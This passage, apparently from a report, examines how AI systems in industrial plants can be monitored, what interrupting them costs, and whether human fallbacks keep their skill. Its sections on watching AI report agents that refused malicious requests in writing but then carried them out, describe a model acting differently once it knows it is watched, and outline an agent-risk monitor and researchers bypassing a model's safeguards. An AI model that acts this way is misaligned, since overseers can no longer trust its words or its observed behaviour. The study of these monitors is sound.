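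Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed. The company sells monitoring tools, and its clients may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many utilities need to improve their monitoring before 2028.

The standard would be less effective at catching a faulty AI than at catching an intruder. The scheduling AI in the earlier illustration could send disastrous output targets from its usual server to the usual power stations every five minutes, and the traffic would look normal. To catch that, the utility has to compare the targets themselves with what the grid needs.

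### Watching an AI through copies

The overseers of an AI system can copy its inputs, its outputs, the actions it takes through other programs and, for many language models, the reasoning it writes before answering. The record of actions is particularly important because an overseer who reads only the model's words might see a refusal and miss what the model does next. In tests with malicious requests, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that several models first refused in writing but later went ahead anyway, often starting with apparently harmless steps such as inspecting files. According to the paper, the refusal was only text and nothing in the program around the model ended the task, so the model kept planning.

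Overseers can also replay the recorded inputs to a second model and compare its answers with the originals. Language models usually include some randomness, so two runs of the same model can differ even when nothing is wrong. Overseers have to measure that normal variation before they can treat a difference as a warning.

Replay can also test only one decision at a time. Suppose the live AI closes a valve by 10% at 9:00, and the second model would have left it alone. The readings at 9:05 reflect the valve's new position, so they don't show what would have happened under the second model's control. To find that out, engineers need a replica, which is a copy of the AI connected to a simulation or duplicate of the plant.

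A test prompt is the AI counterpart of a ping sweep. An overseer might send a plant's AI a false pressure alarm to see how it reacts. If the AI is in the loop, it might open a relief valve. Even if it only gives advice, it might keep the alarm in its memory and base later advice on it.

Updates and restarts carry similar risks. A new version of a model may fix one fault but unintentionally change other behavior, much as NASA's security patch stopped the oven. A restart can erase the AI's record of the past few hours. If the AI then treats the gap as a change in the plant, it repeats the mistake made at Hatch. Overseers can reduce these risks by testing the change on a replica, running the new version on recorded inputs, and installing it when the process can run without the AI.

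Agreeing beforehand which alert leads to which action also saves time. Stouffer and colleagues recommend a written plan for each type of incident, with responses that range from doing nothing to shutting down the process. If an AI disagrees slightly with the second model, an engineer might review the case by the end of the shift. If an AI that is only supposed to read issues a write command, the operator on duty should cut its connection immediately, without calling anyone first. For cases in between, the plan can use the milder restrictions of a staged stop.

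### What the copies leave out

Nozomi Networks, which sells passive monitoring, acknowledges that the method has blind spots. It detects only devices that communicate, and its coverage depends on where the sensors are. It can't read encrypted traffic or show what is happening inside a device. Dragos reports that, at the sites it assesses, security teams are commonly unaware of up to 30% of the devices.

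Specialists disagree about how serious the gaps in passive monitoring are. *ICS Asset Inventory*, a study of one common Siemens controller, notes that some vendors call passive analysis the gold standard, while other professionals argue that more active methods identify substantially more. Nozomi Networks and Dragos both recommend adding carefully limited queries to passive monitoring. Both sell products for this, so they have a commercial reason to point out the gaps.

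Encryption protects commands from tampering but also hides them from the monitor. Engineers can instead install monitoring software on the device itself, where the commands are readable. However, Stouffer and colleagues warn that such software uses computing resources and can slow an OT device, which is the kind of disturbance that passive monitoring was meant to avoid.

Passive monitoring of an AI system has similar blind spots. The system's messages don't show what the model computed to produce them, and its written reasoning is also an output, which may be incomplete. A vendor's AI feature built into a device may communicate only with the vendor's cloud over an encrypted link. A permission the AI has never used doesn't appear in the traffic, so overseers have to check the system's settings to find it.

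Unlike a conventional controller, which behaves the same whether or not there is a tap on its cable, a capable model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is watching. Copying has an advantage over test prompts because it sends the model nothing that could reveal that it is being watched. Even so, a model might learn about the monitoring from documents it reads or from its overseers' reactions. Years of normal behavior are therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a controller.

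### Days to detect, minutes to act

Detection prevents harm only if someone can act on it in time. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, surveys industrial security staff every year. Its *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that 22% of organizations reported an incident in the past year. Those organizations detected nearly half of the incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48 hours, but nearly 20% took more than a month to fix.

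The results for 2026 are worse. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that the share of organizations that had an incident rose to about a third, the largest rise in a single year. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, adds that detection has slowed and that only 15% of respondents say they can run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours.

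These times are much longer than process safety times. In the earlier illustration, a utility's scheduling AI could use up the power reserve in two minutes, and a day is 720 times as long. The pressure vessel with three usable minutes after the trip point would have failed before most security teams knew of a problem.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the security teams, though. Their figures cover cyber incidents, in which an intruder may hide for weeks before doing anything to the equipment. An ordinary temperature alarm can sound within seconds of a tank overheating, whether or not an AI fault is the cause. The slow detection times are more relevant to faults that don't yet affect the process, such as malicious changes to an AI that an attacker hasn't yet exploited. A day's delay in detecting such faults may be acceptable, as long as the attacker doesn't act sooner.

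Process alarms only help if they keep working. In June 1999, a pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, leaked 237,000 gallons of gasoline, which ignited an hour and a half later and killed three people. Stouffer and colleagues report that the pipeline's control system performed so poorly just before and during the accident that its operators couldn't see the problem developing or react to it. A monitor therefore needs its own sensors and computer, as a backup controller does.

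SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) lists remote access and limited visibility of the process itself among the main sources of risk. Plants that monitor only network traffic may therefore be watching the wrong thing if they want to catch a faulty AI.

### Early warning from AI agents

Monitors would have more time if they could predict trouble. The monitor that Perez cites, which gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, comes from *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026). The researchers gave 40 simulated office and computing tasks to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and recorded 357 runs. They were looking for violations made up of steps that each seem harmless. For example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

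After each step, the monitor updates a record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The monitor then treats the run as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level.

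Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from 285 of the runs. At the critical level, about 7% of steps led to a violation and the rest left the agent at that level. The chance of avoiding a violation for five steps is therefore 0.93 to the fifth power, or about 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance of a violation. The monitor makes this calculation separately for each type of task and raises an alert when the chance of a violation passes a threshold.

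In a test on the remaining 72 runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 harmless runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and raised false alarms on 38% of harmless runs. It also took more than half a second per step, while the monitor took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

The type of task accounts for most of this result. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging did. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms on 12% of the harmless runs, which is about as good as the monitor. The results therefore don't show that the monitor can distinguish a dangerous run from a harmless one of the same type.

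Some of the violations may also be false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that their rules record which tool the agent used but not what it sent. If an agent read customer records, removed the private details and emailed the rest, the rules could still flag a violation.

More than half of the test runs contained a violation, a rate that no plant would tolerate in an AI it depended on. Suppose instead that one run in 1,000 contained a violation. An alert from a monitor with the same accuracy would then have only about a 0.8% chance of being right. If a missed fault costs $10 million, responding to such an alert is justified only if the response costs less than about $80,000, even if it prevents the whole loss. That rules out the $2 million and $200,000 stops in the earlier illustration, but the plant could still afford to have an engineer take a closer look.

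The time a 3.7-step warning provides depends on how often the agent acts. If it uses a tool every two seconds, the warning comes about 7 seconds ahead. For a scheduling AI that acts every five minutes, it would come about 18 minutes ahead, enough time for an operator to investigate. But Dhodapkar and Pishori didn't test their monitor on a physical process, where the signs of trouble would differ from those of a data leak.

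Their monitor can also block an action or pause the agent until a person approves. This makes the response much faster, but it puts the monitor in the control path, so every false alarm interrupts the process and does whatever harm an interruption causes.

### Finding out whether watching is fast enough

A plant can answer this question for its own process by timing each part of the response, from the AI's first wrong decision until the corrective action takes effect. If the total is longer than the process safety time, watching isn't enough.

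Suppose the utility checks its scheduling AI every 30 seconds. An operator needs three minutes to understand an alert, cutting off the AI takes ten seconds, and the power stations need another minute to respond. The whole process could take up to 4 minutes and 40 seconds, but the reserve would run out after two minutes. The utility therefore needs an automatic limit on the AI as well as a monitor. The same delay would probably be acceptable for the distillation column at ENEOS, where operators used to adjust the valves only every 15 minutes.

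Measuring these times properly would take an experiment on a replica. Engineers would insert faults when the staff didn't expect them, including slow faults that stay below the usual alarm limits. They would also need to add a realistic number of false alarms, because an operator who has dismissed fifty may be slow to respond to the next alarm. The slowest responses matter more than the average. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, most warnings came between two and seven steps ahead, so a plant that planned for the average of 3.7 would sometimes be too late.

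Surveys could help by separating AI faults from other security incidents and asking how many minutes passed between an AI's first wrong output and somebody preventing it from doing harm. Operators could compare that figure directly with the process safety time.

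## How much harm interruptions have done

The examples so far used invented numbers for the harm an interruption does. Researchers have measured the harm from some real interruptions, including a government order, a national ban and several hundred service outages. To do this, they have to estimate what would have happened without the interruption, usually by following similar people who kept their AI. Nearly everyone in these studies works at a computer and lost an AI assistant, which is a milder loss than losing an AI that was actively controlling a system.

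### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On the night of June 11, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration about a report describing how its researchers had got around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

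Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat but no details. Both versions were still online when the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either version.

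The order required only a partial stop, since American customers could have kept using Fable. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone's access to Fable, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

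The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable answered at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 the script got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The cutoff was abrupt for customers, but it came more than four and a half hours after the written order and nine hours after the phone call, which is slow for an emergency.

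Restoring the models took almost three weeks. A U.S. official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, at first to show that it had already solved the problem. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the company's changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. On June 26 the government approved Mythos for a set of American organizations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until July 7, after which they needed usage credits.

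Fable was slightly less useful after the interruption than before it. Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but the company says the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

People still dispute whether this was a false stop. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't reach the level of capability that made Mythos a threat. Anthropic's tests covered only the technique that Amazon reported, so they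 can't rule out a more serious one.

### What Fable's users lost

*Total Recall*, a commentary by the market research firm Forrester, judged substantial harm to businesses unlikely because Fable had been out for only three days and most companies hadn't yet built it into anything. The order immediately affected the many foreign-born employees at Anthropic who needed the models for their work.

The best measurement comes from a study of software developers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 people who had used Fable during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The data are pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Accepting a pull request is called merging it. Hua compared how each group's merge rate changed over the same dates, so that anything affecting all developers alike, such as a holiday,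 would cancel out.

When Fable was available, its users' merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the suspension, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Before Fable's release, they got about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. So losing Fable may not have reduced merges at all, and probably reduced them by at most about four per hundred pull requests. Users also kept opening pull requests at about the same rate, averaging 4.8 a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua reran the analysis in many ways and found a statistically significant effect, of 3.6 points, only when counting all pull requests and giving each developer equal weight.

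Much can go wrong without lowering the merge rate, though. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author merged the change in 95% of cases, and in 90% nobody else had approved it. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied. If Opus 4.8 had needed twice as many attempts, or had left more for the developer to fix by hand, the code would still have been merged.

The developers' behavior afterwards is also hard to interpret. Fable's share of their pull requests fell from 82% before the suspension to under 1% during it, and recovered only to 27% in the two weeks after. Most of them may have hardly missed Fable, or they may have used it less because it required usage credits for much of those two weeks and its new filter interfered with ordinary coding more often.

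Above all, these developers had a good fallback. They went from a model that solves 80% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test, to one that solves 69%, and Hua suspects the weaker model can do most of the work people give such models. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to a newer model at one of five other releases. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. These developers chose when to switch, so this evidence is weaker, but it suggests that returning to the previous version of a coding model, one of the milder measures in a staged stop, would do little harm.

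Supporters of an immediate stop can fairly cite this episode, because the government removed a leading AI model worldwide in an evening and researchers can barely detect the effect on its users' output. The episode also supports the case for fallbacks, because Opus 4.8 was ready and running. Forrester warns that the next suspension may happen after companies have come to depend on the model. A person can read an error message and pick another model, but a program with "Fable 5" written into its code fails until somebody changes the name, and may then behave differently because the replacement does. Forrester advises companies to list every such program and test the replacements in advance.

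### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023. It lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI had responded to the concerns. Developers in neighboring countries kept their access, so two teams of economists compared their public activity on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with that of Italian developers.

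*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. The comparison ended there because of Easter. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how likely Italian users were to produce something on a given day. But it reduced their daily chance of closing an "issue", which is a reported bug or a request, by about 0.45 percentage points from its normal level of about 1.4%.

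The interruption seems to have briefly helped less experienced users, defined as those with newer accounts. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, after which the effect shrank. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions at the time, and beginners need longer to find the mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

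Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different result by looking at a longer period. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, as measured by a combination of new projects, saved code and pull requests. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more. The productivity loss was largest among the least experienced developers, the group that Kreitmeir and Raschky found doing better.

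The difference in the two studies' lengths probably explains part of this conflict. Someone who loses an assistant can spend a few days finishing work already under way, then run into trouble at the next unfamiliar problem. An effect that was fading by the third day is also weak evidence about the following three weeks. But the studies used different comparison countries and measures of output, so length may not be the whole explanation.

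The ban was also easy to get around. Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Within days, Italian searches for VPN services, which can disguise a user's location, jumped, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference to the results. Even so, both studies measured the loss of one popular AI service while others still worked.

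Investors seem to have expected much more harm. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with greater exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. The lost weeks alone can't explain that gap, because a firm worth ten years of its profits would lose less than 1% of its value from a month without any profit. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules afterwards, or the gap may have had other causes.

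### Outages lasting hours

AI services also often fail by themselves. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. Of these, 709 were disruptions lasting between an hour and a day at 17 companies that develop AI models, or about two a month per company. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that ChatGPT drew about 68,000 user complaints on December 2, 2025, although its complaints on a typical day nearly halved between April 2025 and April 2026. Complaints about Claude rose from almost none in early 2025 to 315,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Complaint counts depend on how many people use a service and how much losing it annoys them, so they don't measure harm.

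The effect of outages first became visible in the stock market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined American share trading while ChatGPT was down. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong), an article from the researchers' university, describes eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, averaging two hours each. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The decline began about half an hour into an outage and was sharper for companies with news that day, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to make sense of the news rather than to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that trading by private individuals fell by 5.6% during outages.

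The outages probably did some harm, but it isn't clear how much. Cheng and colleagues found signs that informed trading in particular had declined, and that trading with AI help makes share prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. But the fall in trading volume doesn't show how much money was lost, because some of the trades people didn't make may have been bad ones.

Wu's own study separates dependence on AI for writing programs from dependence on AI for running them. On the Ethereum blockchain, automated traders compete for small profits, such as those from price differences between exchanges. The public ledger records when a trader releases a new program and every trade the program makes. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of traders releasing new programs was about a third lower than normal. It was similarly low two days later and rebounded on the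 third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual.

Speed explains the difference. Ethereum processes a new batch of trades every 12 seconds, and a trading program has to respond within milliseconds, while a language model in the cloud takes several seconds to answer. The traders therefore use AI to write and test their programs but not to run them. An outage while they are writing a program delays its release by a day or two, and the rebound suggests that much of the work was only delayed.

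A plant whose engineers use AI to write control software would be in a similar position. During an AI outage, the valves would keep moving and a new feature could wait, but a correction to the safety equipment might be urgent. If the outage delays an overdue change to a backup controller's switching point by two days, the plant runs for two more days with a controller that switches too late.

All of these studies share a weakness, which is that outages don't happen at random. ICTbusiness notes that Claude's outages clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models. The results therefore describe losing AI when many people want it, which is useful for planning but may exaggerate the harm at quieter times.

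### Work that can wait

During each of these events, people could turn to another AI service. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to go without any language model for four working days and keep a diary.

Most of the reported harm was delays and lower-quality work. Participants underestimated how long tasks would take, and an English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. One participant stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, while others dropped tasks or postponed them until the study was over. But several participants felt that the work was more their own, and some who reluctantly asked colleagues for help found them more useful than the AI.

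The study is small, and its participants knew in advance when their AI would go away and when it would return. Still, it helps to explain why so little harm has been measured. A developer can fix a bug later, and an investor can skip a trade. Some workers also keep part of the gains from using AI. Wu cites a 2025 study in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. By contrast, a patient in a hospital ward can't wait until the software comes back, and grid operators can't stop controlling the grid's frequency in the meantime.

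### Losing an AI and losing the computers

Most of the better-documented interruptions to physical processes involve ordinary computers. The incidents at the gas utility, the NASA oven and the Hatch nuclear plant all followed trouble with conventional control equipment and involved no AI.

Failures of whole computer networks can make losing an AI look more harmful than it is. A hospital whose network fails loses its patient records, prescriptions and test results along with any AI it uses. If it loses only a program that predicts which patients are about to get worse, the nurses still have everything else and can do their rounds more often.

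Past outages can also make the harm from interrupting an AI system look too small. Staff notice when all their computers go down and switch to paper, but when one AI stops, other software may keep using its last output or misinterpret the missing data, as the safety systems at Hatch did.

Some physical processes that use AI, such as the cooling of Google's data centers, could lose it with little harm. The steam saving reported at ENEOS implies that operators who took over from the AI would use about two thirds more steam until it came back. However, that figure compares steady operation with and without the AI. In a sudden interruption, the operators would first have to notice that the AI had stopped, and then do by hand a job they may not have done for months.

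For a process that can't wait, an average like Italy's 6.4% is of little use, because the cost depends mainly on whether the fallback works. Suppose a handover costs $20,000 in fuel and staff time if it succeeds and $20 million if it fails, and that it fails with probability q. The expected interruption cost is then

C = (1 − q) × $20,000 + q × $20 million

If one handover in a hundred fails, C is about $220,000. If one in ten fails, it is about $2 million. These are close to the costs of the cheap and expensive stops in the earlier illustration, so the same doubtful alarm justifies stopping the AI in the first case but not in the second. But an operator who has seen five smooth handovers can't tell which case applies, because a fallback that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

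### Switching the AI off on purpose

Operators could collect the missing evidence by switching an AI system off at planned times and publishing what happens. This is the drill that ControlAI proposes for AI companies, with records kept. The main obstacle is finding operators willing to do it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its first experiment, in early 2025, that experienced developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools, so taking the tools away would have helped them. It began a larger trial that August but came to regard the results as unreliable, because many more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who still volunteered presumably would lose less by working without it, so the trial probably understates how much AI now helps. The Korean study had the same problem on a small scale. One participant said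 she wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week.

A utility that tested its fallback only on quiet Sunday mornings would also get results that were too favorable. The plant should therefore switch the AI off at random times, within limits that its safety engineers set beforehand. The shutdowns should also vary in length, since the harm in Italy may have taken more than a week to appear. The plant should keep recording for several days after the AI is back on, to include work that staff had only postponed.

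Showing that interruptions rarely cause serious harm takes many trials. If each AI-off period has a probability q of causing serious harm, the chance of getting through n periods without any is (1 − q) to the power n. After 60 periods without harm, an operator can be about 95% confident that q is below 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.5% takes about 600 harm-free periods. One plant holding a drill every two months would need a century to reach 600, but a hundred similar plants that pooled their records could reach it in a year.

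Accidental outages could add to these records with almost no extra work. Wu has published the registry, so a hospital or utility that uses a cloud AI service could look up when the service was down and compare its own logs for those hours with its logs for the same hours on other days. Operators who hold planned drills should also publish the ones they called off, with the reasons. Otherwise the data would leave out any control room that can never find a safe hour to switch off its AI, which is probably where an interruption would do the most harm.

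## Whether the fallback still works when it is needed

On the earlier figures, an average interruption costs about nine times as much at a plant where one handover in ten fails as at a plant where one in a hundred fails. Engineers can test a backup controller against a model of the process. But in many plants and hospitals the fallback is the staff, and their ability to take over may decline while the AI does the work.

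### Why automation removes practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice the operator needs to keep the manual skill for that job. An operator who has only been watching also lacks current knowledge of the process, such as which reading has been drifting for the past hour. Automation tends to fail when conditions are unusual, so the person who takes over needs more skill than normal operation required.

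The first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, but Bainbridge warned that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible.

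CISA warns of the same danger in industrial plants that use AI. Staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and may overlook a safety problem because the AI did. The warning is plausible, but CISA doesn't say how much skill is lost or how quickly. The best-known attempt to measure the loss comes from medicine.

### The Polish endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

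Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool switched itself on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each center, when the doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

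The doctors were also much busier in the second period. Poland had suspended its screening program, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the workload might explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further criticisms, including that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, and that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

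A simple loss of skill also doesn't easily explain one of the study's secondary results. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the tool was introduced. If they had only become worse at working without AI, their detection rate with it should have been at least as high as before. The AI may have helped very little, the patients or working conditions may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

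The center with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the fall may reflect the end of an unusually good run before the AI arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the result as a signal that needs further testing.

### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

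| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. The less experienced doctors' rate stayed above its starting level, but most of that gain disappears after accounting for who did the procedures, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did very few in the last phase.

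The trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, a true fall from 28.3% to about 23% is within the margin of error. The AI also hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much.

The two studies also differed in how long doctors went without AI. In Poland, days with and without it alternated, while in Norway it was removed permanently. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the tool. That would reassure a hospital that wants to give up its AI permanently. But during an interruption, staff work without the AI for a few hours or days and still have the habits they formed while using it, so the Polish study is the closer match.

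Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors.

A fallback can fail because there are too few staff, even if they are all skilled. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a hospital cut its staff to match and then lost the AI, each remaining radiologist would have almost 80% more work.

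### Experiments with shorter exposure

Randomized experiments give clearer evidence of cause and effect, but most have used volunteers and simple tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone solved 12 fraction problems, and some people had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who never had it.

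Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. A second experiment screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the group without AI solving 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

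These people had lost at most ten minutes of practice, not a skill built up over years. They also earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and some may have stopped trying once the help disappeared. An operator responding to an alarm has better reasons to keep trying.

Other experiments also suggest that the kind of help matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had unrestricted AI help did worse in mathematics afterwards, while a tutor designed to guide them largely prevented this. A 2024 study by Karny and colleagues found no later loss or gain. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

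If hints preserve skill better than answers, an AI that advises operators may erode their skills less than one that controls the equipment directly. Once the AI at ENEOS began setting the valves itself, operators no longer had to make decisions about them in normal operation.

### Insulin systems that hand back control

Some automated insulin systems return control to their users so often that the users rarely go long without practice. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, 4,120 users of a current device left its most automatic mode an average of 0.9 times a week. The system triggered 0.4 exits a week, or about 21 a year per person, and users chose the rest. They spent 94.1% of their time in automatic mode and about ten hours a week outside it. *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* reports a similar exit rate, 1.0 a week, but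 only 85% of time in automatic mode.

*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that 33% of users of an earlier model, the MiniMed 670G, had stopped using its automatic mode within a year. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* lists the reasons people stop, including supply problems, frustration with the technology and more work than they expected. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children stopped, and the average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months.

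Newer systems do better, with typical users spending over 80% of their time in automatic mode. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* found that only 3% of participants were known to have quit Loop, an open-source system, within six months, although another 11% stopped sending data for unknown reasons. Training may matter as much as the device. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* describes a group that used only the glucose sensor for the first week. Nobody dropped out, and after a year the group was still using automatic mode 85.6% of the time.

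These studies count exits but don't measure how well people managed their insulin afterwards. Still, frequent exits probably keep users familiar with manual control. If better devices reduce forced exits from 21 a year to one, users may handle that one worse, as Bainbridge predicted for reliable automation.

### When people had to take over

The operators who misread the alarms at DuPont's La Porte plant had been in charge throughout, with no AI involved. They were used to draining liquid from a vent pipe when the pressure rose, and practice with that problem made the wrong explanation more convincing. This time, draining the pipe released a toxic chemical inside the building. An operator who takes over from an AI may make the same mistake, because the most familiar cause of an alarm is the easiest to think of.

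Manual operation has also worked. On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so staff couldn't restore power remotely. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. The distributors had to keep working partly by hand for weeks.

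In March 2019, ransomware locked computers throughout the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, while some of the plants that shape the metal stopped or slowed down. Staff used pen and paper, and Hydro restored its systems from backups instead of paying the attackers. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

In both cases, the staff had run the equipment without the lost systems before, or worked with people who had. A plant that has used AI for ten years may have few such people left. Staff also have to be able to keep working manually until the systems are restored. Norsk Hydro needed weeks to recover, while few respondents in the 2026 SANS survey said they could run their plants by hand for more than two days.

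### Proving that people can take over

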